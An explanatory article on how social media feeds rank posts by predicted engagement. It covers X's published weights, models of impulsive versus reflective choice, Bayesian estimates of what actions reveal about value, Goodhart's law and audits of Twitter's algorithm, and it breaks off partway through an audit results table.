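# Engagement signals and the problem of defining meaningful or healthy interaction in ranking systems

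## How feeds turn reactions into a ranking

A social media feed is a list of posts that a platform selects and orders for each user. Many feeds once showed the newest posts first. Most large platforms now rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, which is the platform's estimate of whether the user will like, reply to, share, or stop to read each post.

These predictions identify posts that people will react to, but not whether the reaction does anyone any good. A reply that thanks the author and one that insults her both count as replies. Platforms have responded by trying to favour interactions that they describe as "meaningful" or "healthy". But people disagree about what those words mean, and a ranking system can act only on what it can compute from recorded signals for a very large number of posts.

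### Terms

Much of the vocabulary here comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which traces the move to predicted engagement at Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter (now X). They wrote the paper after a day-long workshop of 18 people, most of them from platforms, so its findings combine public evidence with what practitioners remember of internal tests.

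Cunningham and colleagues define engagement as an action that a user takes on an item, such as a click, like, comment or share, and include continuous measures such as seconds spent viewing. Retention describes the user rather than the item. It measures whether people keep choosing to come back, and platforms usually track it through daily or monthly active users. Cunningham and colleagues class reports, blocks and mutes as user controls, although X's ranking formula treats a predicted report the same way as a predicted like, but with a negative weight.

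A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something important that nobody can measure directly. Here, that is value, the worth of a post or conversation to the people involved. A like, for instance, is a proxy for having been glad to see the post. A holdout is a random group of users whom the platform keeps on an old or altered version of its system to compare them with everyone else.

### From candidates to a ranked list

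X offers the most detailed public example. On 13 August 2026 it published the code of its For You feed, the view that users see when they open the app, including the weights it gives different user actions. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code, as several readers objected in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The figures below are X's stated settings, and no one outside the company has audited them against the live feed.

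The system first gathers candidate posts. X (2026), in the documentation for an earlier release in May, describes two pools, one of posts from accounts the user follows and one of posts that a machine-learning model retrieves from elsewhere. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, puts the combined total at a few thousand posts.

A neural network then estimates, for every candidate, how probable it is that this viewer will take each of a long list of actions. JOPR counts about sixty such predictions, from liking and replying to muting the author, and none of them is a prediction of "relevance" as such. The system multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The total is the weighted score:

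score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … + w(report) × P(report)

Here P(like) is the predicted probability that this viewer will like this post, w(like) is the weight on a like, and unwelcome actions carry negative weights. Cunningham and colleagues describe a sum of this kind as the typical core of a ranking system, often alongside hundreds of other terms. Facebook took a similar approach in 2018, when it began assigning points to "meaningful social interactions".

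JOPR lists, in order, several adjustments the system makes after computing the sum. If the negative predictions outweigh the positive ones, the system compresses the score into a narrow range just above zero, which ranks the post below every ordinary post. It may lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. It lowers the scores of repeat posts by the same author, so the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the viewer does not follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts the viewer follows. Finally, the system spreads out similar posts. It selects 50 posts in order to show 35, because safety checks after the ranking will remove some.

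### X's weights of August 2026

*X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) both take the weights from the published configuration, and their figures agree. Social Media Today also gives a weight of about 4 for a follow.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
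| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 |
| Viewing time, per second | 0.004 |
| Visit to the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The formula uses how likely a particular viewer is to like a post and how likely that viewer is to report it, not how many likes or reports the post has already collected. Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to Antipov, X's developers added a note to the code on 14 August to correct this misreading. JOPR points out that a coordinated wave of reports might still matter elsewhere, such as in moderation or in the data X uses to train the model.

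The large weight on reports follows from their rarity. X's note puts the average probability of a report at less than a thousandth of the probability of a like, and a number that small would vanish from the sum without a large multiplier. Take a post for which the model makes four predictions (the probabilities are invented, and the remaining terms are left at zero):

| Action | Predicted probability | Weight | Contribution |
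|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5% | 0.5 | +0.025 |
| Reply | 1% | 5 | +0.050 |
| Copied link | 0.1% | 20 | +0.020 |
| Report | 0.004% | −234 | −0.009 |
| **Score** | | | **about 0.086** |

If the report term had a weight of −0.5, equal in size to a like's but negative, it would subtract 0.00002, too little to affect the order of the feed. At its actual weight of −234, it subtracts about a tenth of the positive total. If the predicted chance of a report rose to 0.04%, or one in 2,500, the term would subtract 0.094 and cancel almost the whole score.

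The same reasoning applies to the copied link, which has the highest positive weight in the table and the smallest positive contribution in the example. Foreground Digital points to a comment above the weights in X's file, according to which the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. Because each weight combines the two, the table doesn't show which actions X values most.

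Replies contribute the most to this post's score. Raising the chance of a reply from 1% to 2% would add as much as raising the chance of a like from 5% to 15%. The score does not depend on what the replies would contain.

### Extra weight for conversation

Twitter already favoured replies before it became X. When it released part of its code at the end of March 2023, the code lacked the weights, but Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found some in a readme file. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes the file as first reported. A like counted half as much as a retweet, a reply 27 times as much, and a reply that the author then answered 75 times as much. Twitter later updated the file, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* prints the newer version, so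 the two sets of weights should not be combined.

Twitter used answered replies, with their weight of 75, as a proxy for conversation. An answered reply is the smallest possible exchange, meaning a run of replies in which at least two people answer each other. Foreground Digital's list of the August 2026 weights has no entry for answered replies, but it does include a bonus for mutual followers. According to JOPR, the system adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when the viewer and the author follow each other and the post is an original one, not a reply or a repost. For the post in the example, the reply term would grow from 0.05 to 0.20 and the score from 0.086 to about 0.236. The bonus adds almost nothing to a friend's post when the predicted chance of a reply is near zero.

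X has kept changing the weights. The fullest record of the changes is *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a late-2026 thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of an AI model, and it deserves some caution. Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update*, of 24 November, gives several of the same figures but probably drew on Mick's posts. According to Mick, the weight on a like has risen from 0.5 to 0.708, while the weight on a click has dropped from 0.4 to 0.274. The penalty for "not interested" has grown from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September, about −52.3 in mid-October, −53.07 in early November and then −55.72. The weights on a copied link, a follow and a report remain at 20, 4 and −234, and a reply to a mutual follower's original post is still worth 20.

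Mick presents the "not interested" change as a tougher penalty, and the penalty did grow in absolute terms. But the weight on a like grew faster, so the penalty is now equivalent to about 79 likes, down from about 86 in August. Only the relative sizes of the weights affect the order the sum produces, so a change to one weight is hard to interpret without the others.

Two further changes bear on what X counts as a good interaction. In October its owner, Elon Musk, announced new models for predicting how long people view a post and for finding posts that they read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much influence these models have beside the existing signals. A heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, shares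 or clicks. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, the system ignores predicted replies when it ranks a post with the reply label. This would mean that X no longer values every predicted reply, but the final switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be in force.

### Four levels of optimisation

The claim that platforms "optimise for engagement" is ambiguous because a company sets targets in several places. Cunningham and colleagues identify four such places, and the bonus for mutual followers involved at least two of them.

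At the lowest level, the ranking formula combines predictions about one viewer and one post. X changed this formula by raising the weight on a predicted reply. Platforms use a launch test to decide whether such a change goes out to everyone. The test typically runs for one or two weeks and compares users with and without the change on measures such as clicks, posts viewed and quality. X's shorter test went live on a Friday in July 2026, and the change shipped late the following Monday, according to Protos' *Crypto Twitter is back*. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, reported that replies had gone up by 3.15%, original posts by 1.8% and the reach of small accounts by 1.19%.

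Team goals cover a longer period, usually six to twelve months. A team measures the combined effect of its launches by comparing ordinary users with a holdout group that received none of them. Company goals, the highest level, are totals such as daily active users, revenue, or how often people see posts that break the rules.

Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) reproduces the announcement in which Bier explained the change. He wrote that friends were missing from people's replies and that the reply section had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize." None of his three test figures measures hostility or how many replies came from friends. A formula that gives more weight to predicted replies should produce more replies, whether or not they are friendlier, and a test over one weekend cannot show whether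 users came to like X better.

The levels can also conflict. Cunningham and colleagues report that YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in the holdout. A launch test judged on watch time alone would have rejected the change, even though the longer comparison supported it.

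### Why platforms rely on engagement

Engagement data is plentiful because people produce it continuously as they use a feed, whereas a survey question reaches only a small fraction of users and posts. A like also arrives within seconds of the post appearing, while it may take months to learn whether a user has stopped using the platform. Engagement can therefore provide the many examples a model needs to learn from and the results a launch test needs within a week or two.

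Ranking by engagement is also linked to retention. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, and it includes long-running experiments in which users with roughly chronological feeds spent less time on the platform and came back less. The link varies by action. Workshop participants thought that longer, more effortful and more deliberate actions were better signs that a user would stay, so a long comment would be a better sign than a short one, and a repost with added text a better sign than a bare repost. YouTube acted on a similar idea in 2012, when it switched from maximising clicks alone to counting watch time too. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

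How much weight each action should get is much less certain, even for a company that cares only about retention. Experiments would have to be large and long, and there are far too many combinations of weights to try. Records of past behaviour are easier to analyse, but people who reply a lot differ in other ways from people who don't, so analysts struggle to isolate the effect of replying. Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on the best method. Practice can also diverge widely. Workshop participants named bookmarking a post among the more valuable actions, but X, on Mick's reading, gives it a weight of zero.

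## What a comment, share or reaction reveals about value

X's August formula gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like. Whether weights like these serve the people reading the feed depends on what a reply or a like reveals about the worth of a post. The usual case for ranking by engagement has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People choose which posts to engage with.
2. Their choices express their preferences.
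3. Giving people what they prefer is good for them.
4. Therefore, a feed that gets more engagement gives its users more value.

Economists use the term "revealed preference" for the idea that what people do shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that most of the models platforms build of their users assume this.

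### Testing the premises

People have some choice on a feed, since they can always scroll past a post or close the app, but many of their actions involve very little choosing. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Taxonomy of User Signals* (2025) gives two examples of impulsive actions: resharing a link without opening it, and liking a video without watching most of it. Averaging over millions of clicks removes random errors. But if impulse consistently favours the same sort of post, more data only makes the platform more confident in a wrong estimate of what people value.

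Kleinberg and colleagues challenge the second premise with the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) cites a study of the DVD rental service Quickflix, where the order in which customers watched films differed from the preferences they had stated by queuing them.

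A defender of engagement signals can answer that stated preferences mislead too. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors chose *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later. People might likewise ignore a feed based on what they say they want. This is a reason to treat stated preferences with care, but it doesn't make clicks more reliable.

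The third premise leaves out everyone except the person choosing. Someone may enjoy humiliating a stranger in the replies and still be glad of it on reflection. The exchange satisfies a genuine preference but harms the stranger. The strongest defence of the premise is that a company that overrides its users' preferences substitutes its own judgement of what is good for them. Anwar and colleagues respond that when a person's aims and impulses conflict, the platform has to serve one or the other anyway. Their answer addresses conflicts within one person, but not harm to someone else.

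Even if all three premises were true, more engagement would not necessarily mean more value. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. The viewer has a good reason to watch each instalment but ends up worse off than with the short video.

### The motives behind each signal

A share count does not distinguish between people's reasons for sharing. Suppose five people share a post claiming that a herbal tea cures flu. One believes the claim, one adds a correction, one is making fun of it, one wants to warn relatives who might fall for it, and one shares everything from that account out of habit.

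A click is even harder to interpret, because people often have to open a post to find out whether they want it. People also click to influence what the feed shows them later. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied clicks made by people unsure of their interest. They call it "tolerance" when someone keeps watching or reading after realising that the item isn't what they wanted.

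Zou and colleagues surveyed 6,644 people and then another 3,864, asking about concrete situations such as clicking on a product without buying it. Nearly all of them reported hesitation. The researchers then trained the recommendation models on a video platform with millions of users to treat signs of tolerance differently from signs of interest, and next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. The gain is small and measures return visits rather than value, but it suggests that a platform does worse by its own standards when it counts every click as a success.

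Dwell time, the number of seconds someone spends on a post, is also ambiguous. People may linger because they are enjoying the post, can't follow it, or have put the phone down. Design changes can also alter what a signal means. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that watching a video presumably became a weaker signal on Twitter once videos started playing automatically.

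People don't always like a post because they value it. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter users also used likes to bookmark tweets or to end conversations politely. Even when a like is sincere, it can be unclear what the user liked. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys, where the like could be for the awards, the artist or her dress. Creators also ask for likes because they think the algorithm rewards them. This is an everyday case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it.

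Reactions let people be more specific. The Knight-Georgetown Institute counts buttons such as "insightful" and "respect" among the clear signals. An angry face is less clear, because the person may be angry at the author or at the injustice the author is reporting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an analysis of Mexican front-page news on Facebook in which "love", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions were all associated with more resharing, "angry" most strongly. A high share count does not show which feeling prompted the sharing.

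People comment for the widest range of reasons, including agreement, correction, mockery and warning. The text of a comment would often show which one applies, but a formula like X's does not use it. People share posts for some other reasons, such as entering a prize draw, so a retailer running one may learn very little from shares about whether anyone liked the post.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute places signals on four scales: from impulsive to deliberative, from effortless to onerous, from inferred to stated preference, and from ambiguous to clear. It expects some of these to correlate, since an action that takes a long time is more likely to be deliberate. But signals that take more effort are not always clearer. The taxonomy classifies writing a long comment as deliberative and onerous, but lists comments in general as ambiguous because people comment on both things they like and things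 they dislike. An "insightful" reaction is fairly clear, though it takes only one tap.

*Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) separates three properties of a signal: how faithfully it reflects value, how noisy the platform's estimate of it is, and how well it withstands strategic behaviour by content producers. For users, the paper finds a trade-off between faithfulness and low noise. A platform may therefore have reason to put some weight on a common, ambiguous action that it can predict well, rather than relying only on the clearest actions.

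### How engagement can rise while users lose out

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model to show that a platform can make its users worse off even if it wants only to make them happy. Each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. The model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. As the user works through a stream of items, four quantities determine the outcome:

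- p, the moreishness of the content, is the probability that an item carries the user straight on to the next one without any decision about leaving.
- q, its span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants to continue.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time an item takes.

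A visit has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something from the content. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net benefit of v − W. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self carries on. That lasts a further p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W, because the user gives up other activities and gets nothing in return. Adding the two phases gives:

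expected engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if the expected utility is negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform shows increasingly moreish content (the numbers are for illustration):

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed per visit | User's utility |
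|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engagement doubles over the first four rows while utility falls to zero, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement gives the user zero utility. A platform that tracked session length would see steady improvement until people deleted their accounts.

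Now suppose the platform leaves moreishness at zero and raises the span from 0.8 to 0.9. Visits again grow to 10 items, but this time the user's utility is 10. Both changes produce the same average session length, so the platform cannot tell from that average which one it has made.

Moreish content isn't always harmful, because it may also be more enjoyable. If v in the example rises from 2 by the same amount as p, utility peaks at about 6.5 when p is around 0.55. Engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.9, when visits last between 14 and 15 items and utility is back to zero.

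The same model contains the best case for using engagement, though it applies only to some kinds of content. Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. For instance, if p never exceeds 0.1 and v always stays within 0.1 of 2, a user whose best possible visit lasts five items loses at most about 1.2 units of utility. Most of that potential loss comes from small differences in value, which recur with every item.

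Platforms can look for signs of whether long visits reflect quality or moreishness, the pull to keep going on impulse. Longer visits combined with fewer visitors suggest moreishness, because better quality should increase both visit length and the number of visitors. A platform could also insert a suggested break. If many people leave as soon as they reach it, they were probably continuing on impulse. Surveys could also help check whether long visits are good ones.

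Kleinberg and colleagues did not fit their model to a real platform, and they assume that items are independent and that users don't change over time. The main version also measures engagement only by session length, so it doesn't cover someone who writes an angry reply on impulse and regrets it, although the same conflict between two selves could easily arise there.

### Choosing between tempting and enriching items

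*Recommendation and Temptation* moves the conflict from how long people stay to which item they pick. In the model, every item has an enrichment, which is its real worth to a particular user, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. Users choose the option with the highest choice score:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

Here c, which ranges from 0 to 1, is how much the user's choices depend on enrichment. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher number in place of c, because Anwar and colleagues assume that people think more carefully when rating than when choosing. The user can always choose an option outside the platform.

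Anwar and colleagues illustrate the model with a user whose alternative is online gambling. With invented scores, c at 0.25 for choices and the corresponding number at 0.75 for ratings, the options might look like this:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational video | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | 3.75 |
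| Gambling (off the platform) | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.5 |

A system that follows ratings recommends the informational video, but the user gambles instead. A system that follows clicks recommends the cat video, and the user watches it and gets an enrichment of 2. The best recommendation is the popular science show, because it is tempting enough to keep the user from gambling and has an enrichment of 6. Recommending the cat video alongside it would leave the user worse off, because they would watch the cat video instead. An extra option could not cause this harm if people always chose what was best for them.

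Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with nearly complete information does best by recommending, in each round, the item that maximizes the expected enrichment from the user's choice between that item and the outside option. Sometimes this means recommending something dull so that a student will return to exam preparation.

The evidence that this would work in practice is limited. In a simulation of 1,000 users and 250 items, Anwar and colleagues' system outperformed recommendations based on clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone. They then used 32 million film ratings from the MovieLens website. Those data do not include which recommendations people saw or which they clicked, so the researchers simulated both. They also assumed that the ratings reflected only enrichment, and tested their system on users whose behaviour followed their own model. They say that the approach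 suits YouTube or Netflix better than X or Instagram, where people consume a post almost as soon as they see it.

### Actions as evidence of hidden value

Milli and colleagues treat value as something a platform cannot observe, and each action as evidence about it. The more often people take an action on posts they value, compared with posts they don't, the stronger the evidence.

Bayes' rule turns those two rates into a probability. Suppose that a user values half of the posts she sees. She replies to 4% of the posts she values and 3% of the others, and she likes 20% of the posts she values and 2% of the others. These rates are invented. Then:

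P(valued | reply) = (0.5 × 0.04) / (0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.03) = 57%

P(valued | like) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 91%

The starting probability was 50%, so the reply raised it by only seven percentage points. A reply takes more work than a like, but she replies to posts she doesn't value almost as often as to posts she does. She is ten times as likely to like a post if she values it. If she valued only one post in five, the probability that she valued a particular post would fall to 25% after a reply and 71% after a like, so the like would still be stronger evidence.

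The difficulty in practice is that nobody knows the two rates, because nobody has a record of which posts the user valued. Milli and colleagues deal with this by choosing one action, which they call an anchor, whose relation to value they are willing to assume. On Twitter they used the "See less often" button. Their method makes four assumptions about it:

- Users never click "See less often" on a tweet they value.
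- Whatever else a user has done, valuing the tweet changes the chance that she will click the button.
- The click does not influence any of the other actions.
- Once a user has clicked it, her earlier actions, such as opening the tweet, add nothing further about whether she valued it.

Milli and colleagues applied this to three days of data on notifications sent by Twitter's algorithms. They set the starting probability of value at 50%. To estimate how often people open notifications that they value, they compared algorithmically chosen notifications with random ones, assuming that users valued half of the chosen ones and none of the random ones. They warn that this step is rough because, if Twitter had trained its algorithm to get clicks, people might click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value.

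The table shows the estimated probability that a user valued a tweet, given one action. The last column comes from a simpler version of the model, which didn't account for people often opening a tweet before deciding they want fewer like it.

| Action | Full model | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Click on the notification | 65% | 32% |
| Watching a video | 77% | 25% |
| Reply | 93% | 57% |
| Like | 95% | 67% |
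| Retweet | 96% | 72% |
| Staying more than 20 seconds | 99% | 30% |
| Quoting the tweet | 100% | 100% |

In the full model, a reply is almost as good a sign of value as a like. Assuming a tweet is equally likely to be valued or not, the estimates imply that replies were about 14 times as common on valued tweets as on others, and likes about 19 times. Milli and colleagues did not find a gap at Twitter as wide as the one in the invented example, though such a gap is possible.

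The researchers' figures depend heavily on the structure of the model, as the last column shows. They had a sensible reason for preferring the full version, but they also judged it by whether the results matched their expectations, such as likes counting for more than clicks. The ranking of actions therefore can't independently confirm those expectations. The researchers suggest comparing the estimates with users' survey answers, which they had not yet done.

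The anchor is also imperfect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found some Twitter users reported or dismissed tweets to help their own account or a cause. Someone who dismisses tweets for that reason may be judging the tweets' politics rather than whether they were worth reading.

The approach has an advantage over fixed weights, which add up each action separately, because it can account for combinations of actions. When people opened the app from a notification on their phone and then stayed active for a long time, the estimated probability of value was 91%. When they clicked the notification while already in the app, the same activity gave only 64%, presumably because they would have stayed anyway.

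### Why effort can predict retention

Effortful actions such as replying can be good signs that a user will stay on a platform, as participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop thought, even if a reply is weak evidence that the user valued the post. Suppose that 90% of people who reply to a post return the following week, whether or not they valued it, compared with 70% of people who like one. Replies would then predict retention better than likes, even if likes predicted value better.

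There are reasons to expect this pattern even if the post was not worth reading. Someone who has written an angry reply may come back to see the answer. People who write long comments also tend to be more attached to the platform already, so a long comment is partly a sign of what kind of user wrote it.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute lists long-term retention as a clear signal, but Zou and colleagues caution that people also return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user comes back whenever the expected utility is not negative, so the people with utilities of 5 and 0 in the earlier table both return. A platform can use retention to detect that it has driven people away, but not to distinguish between those two users.

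Even that inference depends on the reflective self deciding when to open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people also see a platform's content when friends share it elsewhere, before they have decided to visit.

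## What happens when engagement is optimised

A like or a reply can be good evidence that someone valued a post and still be a poor thing to maximise. The evidence holds on average across all the posts people see, but a ranking system selects the posts with the highest scores. A post can score highly because it is valuable or because something else about it makes people react, so a system that selects strongly on the score will promote many posts of both kinds.

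Optimising engagement raises the problem behind Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable when it is used as a target. The law goes back to a 1975 remark by the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. It describes a regulator who has a goal but can act only on a measure of it. On a social media feed, the platform is the regulator, value is the goal and engagement is the measure.

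### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In **regressional** Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so selecting for the measure also selects for the noise. Of a hundred notices about road closures, the one with the most comments is probably useful, but some of those comments may only be correcting a misspelled street name. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental form because it occurs whenever a measure is inexact.

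**Extremal** Goodhart arises when extreme values of a measure occur under conditions unlike those in which its relationship to the goal was observed. Among posts by friends, 20 comments may well mean a better conversation than five, but a post with 5,000 comments is more likely to be a public row than an even better conversation. The platform may have fitted too simple a rule to ordinary posts, or the relationship may really change at some point. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this form is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change can be sharp.

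In **causal** Goodhart, the platform's own intervention breaks the link between the signal and the quality it is meant to indicate. Suppose good posts attract comments, so the platform opens a comment box under every post and suggests ready-made replies. Comments increase, but the posts are no better, and a comment is now weaker evidence that a post is good.

**Adversarial** Goodhart involves other people who respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 finding at Facebook that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of its most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to copy and repost material that had already done well. Publishers and political parties also adapted what they posted after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

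### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that the engagement a post gets, E, is the sum of its value, V, and its provocation, N, which stands for everything else that makes people react. Both are measured from the average post, so zero is average, and both follow a bell curve. V has a standard deviation of 1, which means that about two-thirds of posts lie within one unit of the average. The expected value of a post with a given level of engagement is then:

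expected V = E × Cov(V, E) / Var(E)

The covariance, Cov(V, E), measures how far value and engagement rise together, and the variance, Var(E), measures how widely engagement varies. Because E = V + N, they work out as:

Cov(V, E) = 1 + Cov(V, N)

Var(E) = 1 + Var(N) + 2 × Cov(V, N)

In the mildest case, provocation is unrelated to value and also has a standard deviation of 1. The covariance of engagement with value is then 1 and the variance of engagement is 2, so a post with an engagement of 4 has, on average, a value of 2 and a provocation of 2. Only about one post in 430 scores that high. Its value is well above average, but a post equally far up a ranking by value alone would have a value of about 2.8.

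The table shows what happens to the same post under other assumptions.

| Standard deviation of N | Correlation of N with V | Cov(V, E) | Var(E) | Expected value at E = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | 1.8 | −1.3 |

In the third row, Cov(V, N) is −0.5 × 1 × 2 = −1, which cancels the 1 that comes from value itself. However strongly the platform selects on engagement, the posts it finds will be no more valuable than posts chosen at random. In the fourth row, they will be less valuable than random posts.

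Selection does harm only when the correlation multiplied by the standard deviation of N is below −1. Since no correlation can be lower than −1, this requires provocation to vary more than value does. If posts vary a lot in value and only a little in provocation, engagement is still a useful guide on average, even when provocative posts tend to be worse.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score. But applying the same discount to every post leaves the order of the feed unchanged, so the correction only helps when some kinds of post are noisier than others. Suppose holiday photos follow the first row of the table and political posts follow the second. A photo with an engagement of 3 has an expected value of 1.5, while a political post with an engagement of 5 has an expected value of 1. Ranking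 by expected value instead of engagement therefore moves the photo above the political post.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the law. In the weak version, pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal, while in the strong version it does harm. The paper proves that which version applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between goal and measure, meaning how often the gap is extremely large.

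Suppose we change the mildest case by replacing one post in every 1,000 with bait that has a value of −1 and a provocation of 6, so that its engagement is 5. The correlation between value and engagement over all posts only falls from 0.71 to 0.70, so an analyst who checked only that figure would see almost nothing wrong. But only about one ordinary post in 5,000 reaches an engagement of 5, so bait outnumbers ordinary posts at that level by about five to one. The average value of posts with an engagement of 5 or more falls from about 2.7 to about −0.4.

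### What the most engaging posts contain

Nobody can measure V and N directly, so researchers have looked at what highly engaging posts have in common. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, which found that people shared posts about the author's political opponents (the out-group) about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. Out-group language had about 4.8 times the effect of negative emotional language. The sample was nearly 3 million Facebook and Twitter posts from news media and members of the US Congress (Hedrih, 2025, *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media*). These are mostly professional communicators, so the result may not apply to what friends write to each other.

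Facebook came closer to measuring value by asking users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". In a 2020 internal analysis, posts with very high reach were less often good for the world, and more often bad for it, than the average post. The pattern was strongest in the top 1–2% of posts by reach, as extremal Goodhart would predict. Cunningham and colleagues don't give the size of the difference. They also cite a 2019 internal analysis in which posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality by Facebook's own scoring system.

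Evidence of this kind can mislead because it covers only posts that the ranking selected. Suppose that engagement and quality are unrelated, and that a feed shows only posts whose two scores add up to at least 10. A post with an engagement score of 2 then needs a quality score of 8 to appear, while a post with a 9 for engagement needs only a 1 for quality. Among the posts that people see, the more engaging ones will have lower quality scores on average, even though the two scores are unrelated in the full pool. Cunningham and colleagues warn about this problem, which could also affect Facebook's result on reach, since ranking partly determines a post's reach. Participants in their workshop still thought there was often enough evidence of a real negative relationship, especially for posts about politics and health. Facebook and two other platforms had modified their ranking for such posts.

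*Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) found that Twitter's algorithm cut the visibility of tweets with no likes by about 88%. Among tweets that people had retweeted, the algorithm boosted visibility by around 75% across most of the range of engagement, but by only about 34% near the top. Twitter's feed was therefore less extreme than a system that simply picks the posts with the highest engagement rates.

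### An audit of Twitter's feed

A hostile feed may reflect the accounts a person chose to follow rather than the ranking algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025) reports an audit designed to separate these two influences. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order.

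The table gives the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones. The unit is the standard deviation (SD) among the chronological tweets.

| Outcome | Difference in SD |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
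| Hostility to the political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of their own out-group | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 |

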